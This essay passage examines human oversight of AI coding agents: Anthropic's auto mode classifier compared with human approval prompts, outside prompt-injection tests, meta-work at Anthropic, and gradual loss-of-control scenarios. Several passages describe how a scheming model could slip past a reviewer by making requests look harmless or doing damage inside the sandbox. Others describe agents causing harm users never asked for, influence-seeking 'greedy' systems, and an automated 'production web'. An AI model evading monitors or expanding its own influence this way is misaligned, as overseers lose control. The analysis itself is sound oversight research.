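To find out whether the swap makes people less safe, Anthropic compared the two reviewers on commands known to be dangerous. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

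The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

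Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5 per cent, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits the laboratory experiments on automation complacency.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, and even a check half as good as auto mode would have caught three times as many commands as the testers did. It is less clear how far the result applies outside the study. The testers had nothing to lose if a folder disappeared from somebody else's test environment, and may not have known whether it mattered. Developers at work know their own systems and worry about damaging them, so they might catch more. But people tend to try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were obvious. Anthropic's examples show that harmful actions in real use often look like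 sensible problem-solving taken a step too far, which would be harder for both people and classifiers to catch.

Each tester faced only one planted command, so the drop from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people at different points in their sessions, rather than the same people before and after they tired. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, they might have done badly from the start. Placing the command at random would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which is the other mistake a reviewer can make.

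Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, benefits when agents can work longer without interruption, and published the experiment in the article that announced the new default. Anthropic recorded the testers' answers, but the article does not list the dangerous commands. If the commands came from categories Anthropic had already written into the classifier's rules, such as mass deletion or sending data to outsiders, a high score would be unsurprising.

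The study also compares auto mode only with the existing permission prompts. No group saw, say, five prompts in a session instead of 50, or got a plain explanation of what each command would do. The study is good evidence that a long series of prompts protects people poorly, but it provides little evidence about how well a person could review a few important actions.

An independent experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, supports part of the finding. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions by approving each one, leaving the review to a model or writing rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other two methods. In most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action at the time. Participants who wrote rules had mostly chosen "ask me", which returned the decision to them at the moment when they were least likely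 to make it well.

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe the harm was, from 0 for overwriting a scratch file to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Damage such as deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

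Real sessions avoid the artificial setting of the experiment, but nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. The most careful users may keep manual approval for the most dangerous work, as Anthropic recommends. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure and then verifies each step by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more chances to delete a live database, however closely users pay attention. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives an agent more time to do damage, and they still had better outcomes.

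The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged. At Anthropic's rates, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 100,000, making auto mode slightly worse. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones may be equal, but without the real rates the comparison can't show which mode causes less harm per session. The comparison also depends on a model's judgement of what the user wanted, and misjudging consent was the classifier's most common mistake.

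Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. The safety organisation Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models without the check, so this test mostly shows that the models themselves resisted the attacks. The effect of a separate reviewer is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19 per cent to just under 6.

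### What experienced users do

People who stop approving actions may still be watching. Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, a month before auto mode existed. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

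Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. In its account, a new user checks each action before it happens and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring human approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an obvious stake in this conclusion because it would have to follow such rules.

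The reading is plausible, and other evidence supports parts of it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents when necessary. But Anthropic reported the two trends separately, so all the additional interruptions could have come from sessions in which experienced users still approved actions by hand. Sessions without approval would then have gained no supervision. The figures also count interruptions per turn. If experienced users give the agent work that takes twice as long per turn, interrupting 9 per cent of turns means slightly fewer interruptions per hour than interrupting 5 per cent did before. The technology site The Decoder summed up the same data less favourably, writing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

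Both trends have other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code's default at the time also pushed newcomers towards manual approval, so part of the later change may only show that people had found the settings. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. People who used Claude Code that heavily may have been unusually willing to trust an agent from the first week.

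A count of interruptions doesn't measure how well users supervise agents. Researchers would need to know how many harmful actions agents attempted and what share of them users stopped in time. In Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting, the most common was to supply technical context or a correction, at 32 per cent, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17 per cent. Stopping something dangerous is not among the leading reasons. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65 per cent of their respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This is partly to be expected, because dangerous commands are rarer than misunderstandings. Still, most of the recorded interruptions are guidance, and a user who is excellent at keeping an agent on task can still miss a command that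 leaks a password.

### Is an automated check still oversight?

Oversight, as defined at the outset, is something people do. A fuse cuts the current to a faulty appliance even if nobody in the house understands wiring, but the electrician who chose the fuse and can test it is the person who oversees the wiring. Similarly, a classifier that blocks a bad command prevents harm but is not in itself oversight. Whether oversight survives depends on what people can still notice and correct once the classifier is in place.

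There is a good argument that users lose very little with auto mode. Judging by the testers, the approvals it replaced were mostly a formality, and they are hardly worth defending if they catch only one dangerous command in twenty late in a session. Auto mode's check works as well on the five-hundredth action as on the first. It also gives some protection to people who had switched off the prompts altogether, so it is almost certainly an improvement for the quarter of sessions that started that way. People who no longer have to answer dozens of prompts could focus instead on the agent's plans, where users evidently do exercise judgement.

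She may also spend it on something else. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when he needs to. A developer with four sessions is unlikely to know in any detail what each of them is doing. She no longer sees the individual actions, each of which used to tell her something about how the agent worked, even if she approved it in a second. Endsley and Kiris found that people who left decisions to a machine understood their situation less well when the machine broke down. Auto mode is designed to return to manual approval after repeated blocks, so the user then has to judge the session's most doubtful actions without having followed the ones that led up to them.

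Catalini and colleagues worry about shared blind spots, and that worry applies here too. In March, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of the two models it could supervise was also Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. If a model mistakes a database for a test copy, a second instance of it may well make the same mistake. Separating the roles helps, because the reviewer has no task to finish, and so does withholding the agent's reasoning from the reviewer, as Anthropic does. But neither measure gives the reviewer information that the agent lacks.

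The experiment offers a small piece of evidence that people would catch few of the dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier misses. Testers caught six of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5 per cent, compared with nearly 15 per cent of those it blocked, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people too. Having a typical tester review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The classifier's weaknesses are therefore a poor reason to bring back the old prompts, but they may be a good reason to add a different kind of reviewer, such as a specialist with plenty of time to examine a few actions.

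These checks do not address some of the most serious risks. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not defend against a model that schemes, meaning one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving frontier models are weakening.

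Someone still has to check the classifier, and reading through the actions it approved is hardly practical. Suppose one action in 5,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 17 per cent of those. An auditor would have to read about 29,000 actions to find one miss, which would take some 490 hours at a minute each. Planting dangerous actions and counting how many get through, as Anthropic and Apollo did, takes much less work, but such tests can find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. They also go out of date whenever the developer changes the classifier or the agent.

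Users can adjust the check by adding their own rules. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like Claude to act on his behalf with another person. Companies can choose their own default or turn auto mode off. Someone who uses these controls is still overseeing the agent, though less directly. But Vorwerck's examples come from customers whom Anthropic chose to feature, and a user who never opens the settings gets the developer's preferred balance between safety and interruption.

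She also has to rely on the developer for most of the evidence for that balance. OpenAI has published the code and the policy behind Auto-review. Anthropic has not released the source of auto mode, so researchers have to test it from within Claude Code, as *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, did. A company that wanted to know how often auto mode misses dangerous commands in its own systems would have to plant some and count how many get through.

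## What do people do once AI agents produce the work?

A developer who stops approving each action an AI agent takes frees up part of her day. The fullest account of what people do with that time is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), a study by Anthropic's economists of the company's own staff. It draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, surveys, calendars, Slack communication patterns, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. The economists think the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy because it has rebuilt its work around AI.

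### Six agent hours for every human hour

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. That figure covers only interactive sessions, which an employee starts and steers. Agents that run entirely by themselves add more hours, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the study.

According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, human hours are the headcount times 40 hours a week, and agent hours include those of any helper agents that a session starts. On this measure, the average employee was responsible for about 240 hours of agent work a week. In the research organisation, where the ratio was 19 to one, the figure was 760 hours, equivalent to four or five agents running day and night. An agent hour is a rough unit, though, because an agent can spend it writing a whole program or rerunning a test that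 keeps failing.

Engineers were also making about five times as many code commits (saved changes to a program) as in December 2025. Because Anthropic was growing fast in the same months, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so, and found that output rose after adoption. They caution that adoption wasn't random. An engineer may start using agents just when she begins a project that needs a lot of code. They also note that more code is not necessarily better.

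The study compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same folder. It found no significant difference in how much of the code engineers deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is the best evidence in the study that working faster has not lowered quality, but it is limited because engineers usually remove a flaw only after somebody has noticed it. If they read agents' code less closely, a low removal rate could mean either that the code is good or that its flaws have gone unnoticed.

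### What reading everything would take

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read all that their agents write. They started from the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

One hour of reading therefore covers 20,000 tokens. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the results by department. The last column of the table shows the number of tokens calculated from those results.

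| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

Hochstein points out that a week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not read it all even if she never slept. If she spent 40 hours only reading, she would get through about 9 per cent.

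The estimate could be too low, because deciding whether a piece of code is correct takes far longer than reading ordinary prose at 250 words a minute. It could also be too high, because much of the output is presumably drafts, commands and progress notes that nobody needs once the work is finished. But even if only a tenth of the output matters, the engineer would still have 42 hours of reading a week.

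If a company required a person to review everything at this volume, its engineers would sign off on work they had not read, like the admissions officer with forty seconds for each file. An engineer with ten hours a week for reading would have to cut her agents' output to about a fortieth of its current level to review all of it.

She could instead read a random sample. In ten hours she can read 2.4 per cent of the output, so if one passage contains a serious error, she has a 2.4 per cent chance of reading it. If the same error appears in 100 unrelated places, her chance of reading at least one of them is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 91 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal an error that an agent makes repeatedly, but it will nearly always miss a single command that deletes a database. Her chance of catching an error is lower still if she might not recognise it when she reads it.

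### What meta-work consists of

Anthropic's employees responded by spending more of their effort managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". This includes instructing agents, monitoring them and building tools to check their output. It grew from 10 per cent of the average employee's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Hochstein reports 29 per cent for infrastructure, the highest share of any group.

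An automated classifier produced these figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. A single line gives little evidence of whether someone was managing an agent or doing the job themselves. The 22 per cent is a share of sessions, some of which are much longer than others. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), drawing on a Guardian article, wrongly described it as a share of employees' time.

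The category also combines tasks that have very different effects on oversight. Besides guidance and enabling work, people check whether results are right. The table sorts some typical tasks.

| Task | Kind of work | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification for a run with several agents | Guidance | What the agents build |
| Telling an agent which customer a request is about | Guidance | Whom the result serves |
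| Letting an agent write to a file or use an account | Enabling work | Whether it can continue |
| Starting a fifth agent while four are busy | Enabling work | How much gets done |
| Reading a finished change before it goes live | Checking | Whether an error gets through |
| Building a dashboard of failed runs | Checking | What people can notice |
| Setting one agent to review another | Checking, handed to a machine | How much a person still has to read |

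Standing instructions are harder to classify. Employees had written a few hundred of these for their agents, and a year later there were 8,500 (Fortin, 2026, *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*). An employee who writes one is giving guidance, but the agent then follows it without asking, even in cases she didn't foresee and after the reason for it has gone. Written records can mislead agents in the same way. Agents kept sending one employee requests for T-shirts and mugs long after someone else had taken over the job, because that employee's name was on a months-old document about company merchandise.

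We therefore cannot tell from the rise from 10 to 22 per cent whether people steer their agents more or less than before. Some of the interviews suggest a lot of enabling work. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". An engineer compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Hochstein connects this with an older paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues on what would make automation a good team member. One of its conditions is that the machine keeps track of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Otherwise, it cannot determine when an interruption is worthwhile, so the person has to open every request to find the urgent one.

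Other findings suggest that people guide the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that the median employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth explains part of the increase, but even technical staff who manage nobody spend 16 per cent more time in meetings. Wilmers and colleagues suspect that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which people have to talk through. If so, some of the most important guidance happens in meetings, and a classifier that reads chat summaries cannot count it.

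People may well be giving more guidance in total but less for each piece of work. Suppose an engineer used to spend ten hours a week deciding what to build, and made 20 commits. She now spends 15 hours and makes 100. She would truthfully say that she thinks about goals more than she used to, since her hours of guidance have risen by half, but the time she spends on guidance for each commit has fallen from an average of 30 minutes to nine.

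### When the person becomes the delay

In interactive sessions, about 80 per cent of the elapsed time was spent waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now "the bottleneck for agent output". This describes the workflow accurately, but people usually want to widen a bottleneck, and here that means getting the person to answer faster or not asking her at all.

If agents work for only a fifth of a session, removing every wait would make the session five times as fast. But during some of those waits, a person reads a result, asks a colleague, or realises that she asked for the wrong thing. During others, she is on a break, such as lunch. The 80 per cent of the session spent waiting includes both, so a manager who sets out to reduce it will see cutting either kind as progress.

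Hochstein notices that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A factory owner worries about idle presses because she has paid for them and they take up floor space, but an idle agent costs very little. It matters more what the wait delays, and for many tasks that may be nothing anyone needs today. Even the owner of the bracket plant lets her presses stand while somebody measures the first bracket of a batch. If her accounts recorded idle minutes but not the faulty batches that measuring prevents, stopping the measurements would look like an improvement.

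In Fortin's article, the advice follows naturally from the statistic. The article comes from Kin, a company that sells software for controlling what agents may do, and offers "five ways to spend less attention per decision". It advises users to write down everything that never needs their input, so that agents stop asking about it. It also recommends having agents present two or three options with a recommendation, so that users can answer from a phone in a hallway. When an app sends more than ten requests in a minute, Kin holds the rest until the user settles them all with one answer.

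Each of these saves time, and the hold at least stops a runaway agent until somebody responds. But a person responding from a hallway knows little beyond what the agent chose to tell her. She is still at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because nothing happens without her approval, but that approval reflects less of her own judgement.

Fortin still wants agents to wait for a person's approval before they send messages outside the team, delete data, spend money or merge changes into the main version of a program. He also passes on a suggestion that people stop starting new work when finished changes pile up faster than they can read them. Unlike the other advice, this limits production to what reviewers can handle. Fortin gives it only one sentence, probably because it would reduce the output the company bought the agents to produce.

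### Judging goals instead of reading output

People have never supervised large amounts of work by reading everything. A good newspaper editor prevents more errors by deciding which stories to run and whom to trust with them than by checking every sentence. Similarly, an engineer with 424 hours of unread output might do more good by spending an hour considering whether the project should exist than by spending it reading. Meta-work can also improve oversight directly. For example, a monitor that flags every agent that opens the payroll folder may take an afternoon to build, and it then covers far more sessions than its builder could.

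One team at Anthropic, for example, used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 the team built a system that let agents write the text, then moved on to writing evaluations, which test how well a model does something, and prompts for Claude. Its members now decide what counts as good writing, drawing on their years of practice doing the writing themselves.

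Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the study, had argued in January that such judgement is valuable. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he said that Claude can produce a broad overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. He added that Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which made human direction of those tasks more valuable. Human attention can be both valuable and a bottleneck, but a company notices the delay every day and sees the value only when somebody catches a mistake.

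A year earlier, when employees could still follow most of the work, they described how they divided it with Claude. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They reported using Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to verify, dull, or low-stakes, and mostly kept high-level design and matters of taste for themselves.

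They also expected that boundary to move, and it already was. The number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed human input had risen in six months from ten to about 20, and the share of its use that went on design and planning had risen from 1 to 10 per cent. One engineer compared the growth of trust to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of routes they knew, and finally for the daily commute.

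The 2025 survey relied on self-reports from people the researchers had approached directly or through internal channels, and the 2026 study measured different things. Nobody appears to have asked the same engineers again how much they fully delegate. But people who validate most of the work they receive cannot keep doing so by reading it once each week's output takes ten working weeks to read. Either they now fully delegate much more, or they have found ways to validate work without reading it, such as automated tests.

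People's good judgement is less reassuring if they can't keep it without contact with the work. A security engineer in the 2025 interviews recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. The engineer could recognise the danger only from experience. Some colleagues worried that they were losing the deeper skills they needed to criticise code. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators in 1983.

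Changes in staffing may weaken that contact further. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50 per cent more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025, and hiring managers now give less weight to technical expertise in a particular field. Someone with excellent general judgement who joined a department last month may still not know which of its databases is live.

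### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026, Anthropic also published figures on its most sensitive work, the development of new AI models. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report three things: how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first measure places work on a scale according to how far AI, rather than people, is building the next model. In August, AI led 26 per cent of this work at Anthropic, and about 30,000 agents were running at once.

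Anthropic has somewhat more than 3,500 employees, including lawyers and recruiters, so 30,000 agents would be eight or nine per employee. If each agent takes one action a minute and a person needs a minute to review an action, reviewing them all would take 30,000 people working around the clock. At this scale, machines have to do nearly all the monitoring, and people can examine only what the machines pass on to them.

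The second measure is meant to cover this, since it concerns people's ability to oversee what agents do on Anthropic's systems and to intervene. It is unusual for a company to report on oversight alongside its production figures, and doing so makes a decline in oversight harder to overlook. Still, a monitor that covers an agent's actions might not catch a harmful one, and coverage is much easier to measure than the ability to detect harm.

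Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures like these. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, is an early example of such access. It examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside evaluators have therefore seen more than before, but the public has to trust their interpretation of the redacted evidence.

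Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its figures to change if AI companies coordinated to slow development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. The number of agents per person therefore partly reflects competition between companies, and people could choose a lower number.

### Where the next supervisors will learn the work

Hiring managers now look for judgement that usually comes from years of junior work, but Anthropic has shifted its hiring away from juniors. Juniors fell from 27 per cent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff. Outside the technical departments, the junior share hardly changed, according to Park. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI.

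Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that these figures are shares, not numbers of people. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent of the total. A company that grew this way from 100 employees to 300 would have gone from about 13 junior technical employees to about 24. So Anthropic may well be training more juniors than before, but it has added experienced people much faster.

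Hochstein worries that if companies across the industry stop hiring junior engineers, there will eventually be no senior ones. A firm as attractive as Anthropic can recruit people trained elsewhere, but not all firms can do this at once. Catalini and colleagues call this problem a missing junior loop.

The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 100 senior supervisors, of whom ten leave each year. It hires 30 juniors a year, and a third of them become supervisors after five years, replacing those who leave. Then it cuts junior hiring by two thirds, to ten a year, the same proportion by which Anthropic's junior share fell. For five years the number of supervisors stays the same, because juniors hired before the cut are still being promoted. After that, only about three new supervisors arrive each year, and within another five years the industry has lost about a third of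 its supervisors. If it then starts hiring more juniors, the first of them will take five years to become supervisors.

The model assumes that the industry still needs 100 supervisors and that training still takes five years. Better agents might reduce the number of supervisors needed, and AI might shorten their training. One senior engineer told Anthropic in 2025 that the tools made junior colleagues more productive and bolder in the projects they took on. Another regretted that junior people came with questions less often. The same junior engineer may now finish harder projects and understand less about why they worked. As with Shen and Tamkin's developers, much may depend on how she uses the assistant.

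People might also learn judgement by supervising agents from their first day, much as some of the mill workers Zuboff studied came to understand the plant through its data. But those workers had already worked with the pulp by hand. Nobody yet knows how well someone can judge code without having written much of it, because there hasn't been time for a generation to train that way.

Anthropic has given employees stock, set up an early warning system for jobs at risk, and moved people into new roles. Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of these measures "directly address the slowdown in junior hires". Hiring managers also have to recognise judgement in an applicant. Hochstein doubts that Anthropic has an interview specifically for testing it, and guesses that the company tries to infer it from the usual coding and system design exercises.

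### How far other companies resemble this one

Anthropic is an extreme case. It makes the tool, gets new models first, and more than half of its staff are technical. One employee spoke of an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. The company also has reasons to describe its product as transformative, which is a reason to be wary of the productivity figures in particular. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market within weeks. The reading-time estimate is less flattering, because it shows the company producing far more than its people can check.

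For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This fits the pattern at Anthropic, but most of the companies were represented by a single interview, and the sample would not have included firms that had tried Claude and dropped it.

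The title of Cawley's (2026) article on these interviews, *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, comes from a description of moving people to work "that AI can't yet accomplish". Bainbridge criticised control-room designers for leaving operators with leftover work of this kind. With AI agents, the leftover work also keeps changing. A worker who learns to check one kind of output may find within months that an agent does the checking and that her job is now another task that agents can't yet do.

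Cawley also reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Anthropic's own study found that work in private messages and unlogged meetings had become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", because agents can use only what somebody has written down. Open records also help people oversee agents, but an employee who feels watched may hesitate to record doubts about a result.

Heavy use of agents has spread beyond AI companies. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But few ordinary departments are likely to produce as much agent output per person as Anthropic's do, and the case for giving up on reading that output depends on its volume. If a finance department used agents a fifth as much as Anthropic's does, each person would have less than nine hours of reading a week, which they could still do.

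## How could many small handovers lead to a catastrophe?

If the bracket plant can no longer correct its machines, its owner goes out of business and her customers buy brackets elsewhere. The damage spreads much further if every other supplier has made the same changes, or if nobody can bear the losses from stopping the machines.

People could stay numerous and prosperous and still lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way of ever regaining that influence.

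In a gradual loss of control, people give control to AI, and nobody can identify the day they lost it. This differs from the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system surprises its makers and quickly takes control.

### From one reviewer to a whole economy

The chain starts inside a firm, where checks weaken and stay weak. This can happen only if someone gains from checking less and errors are too rare or too delayed to change her mind. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows that she can gain even when her employer loses. Suppose a worker would pay $30 to avoid writing a report, and giving it to an AI costs the firm $10 more in expected errors than it saves. She delegates it, although the firm would rather she didn't. This link has the best evidence of any in the chain, including laboratory work on automation complacency and the testers who approved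 most of the commands Anthropic planted.

Next, rivals have to follow. A firm that checks less must be cheaper or faster for long enough to win customers, and its losses must come late or fall on other people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could take over the work if they are faster, even if their output reflects human values less well. The evidence is mixed, because firms clearly feel the pressure, but the banks that restricted their agents show that firms can resist it.

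For a catastrophe to follow, firms would then have to deal mainly with one another's AI systems. The wholesaler's agent already orders steel, and the supplier could have an agent take the order. But trade between the two agents still serves people as long as a person wants the brackets at the end. People would lose their influence only if much of the trade stopped depending on human customers and workers, which is conjecture today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending in the United States at about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour at about 60 per cent.

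Finally, switching the machines off must do more harm than the people who could do it will accept. The wholesaler needed 21 reviewers to restore its checks and might have hired them from other firms, but a whole economy has no other firms to hire from. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that once AI systems do most of what happens in the world, almost everyone doing anything, including the AIs, will oppose rolling the changes back.

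Skill loss adds to this dependence. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and fades as she delegates. She delegates more when the AI is better than she is or when people around her delegate. Depending on where she starts, she can end up in one of two lasting states. Once her skill is almost gone, removing the AI may not restore it, because she has so little left to build on. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proves that a similar split occurs in its own model, where short-term gains can lead to long-term losses.

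"Irreversible" is too strong a word for the first model, though, because its equations let skill recover from any level above zero once people stop delegating. If learning follows an ordinary S-shaped curve, returning to half of full skill takes about 3.3 times as long from 1 per cent as from 20 per cent. Recovery is possible, but it may be too slow if people need the skill urgently. Many firms depend on their software to some degree, but nobody has shown that a whole economy has lost the ability to do without AI.

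If each of the four links had an even chance of holding once the previous one had, the whole chain would have about a 6 per cent chance of holding. The number is only an illustration, but it shows why a story can be unlikely even when every step sounds plausible. The calculation also assumes that there is only one route to catastrophe, while in the main accounts of gradual catastrophe there is more than one.

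### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two versions of the catastrophe. In the slow one, called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, but most of what they care about is harder to measure. For example, a city might reward an AI for reducing reported crime. At first the AI sends patrols to the right streets and crime really falls. When that stops working, it can still improve the figure by making crimes tedious to report.

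Human institutions already pursue measures that no longer track what people want. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical post, summarises the argument that AI could make this worse. Goals that are easy to measure are easier for everybody to pursue, but the gap between them and hard-to-measure goals is much wider for machine learning than for people and their institutions. AI could therefore keep pushing a measure long after it stops tracking what people want.

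The city could add a survey of how safe residents feel, but the AI could then find ways to improve the survey results without making residents safer. In the discussion under his post, Christiano wrote that developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people, for instance by rewarding actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that people could see the problem only by understanding facts that are beyond human comprehension.

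In Christiano's second version, training produces "greedy" patterns, meaning systems that try to expand their own influence. Nobody designs them to do this, but they spread because systems that gain influence tend to last, as in an ecosystem or a competitive economy. Christiano counted control of the military as a central example of such influence, so this version can end in the use of force.

He was describing what failure would look like if it happened. His median expectation was that people would align AI (get it to try to do what they want) well enough to avoid catastrophe.

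### The production web

In Christiano's slow version, the catastrophe happens because people reward the wrong things. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) emphasizes competition between companies more. His story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly. It spreads through nearly every industry, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

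The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they start to trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. One member adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Each firm now more or less maximises production in its industry, but its exact objectives are encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that people trained early in the boom.

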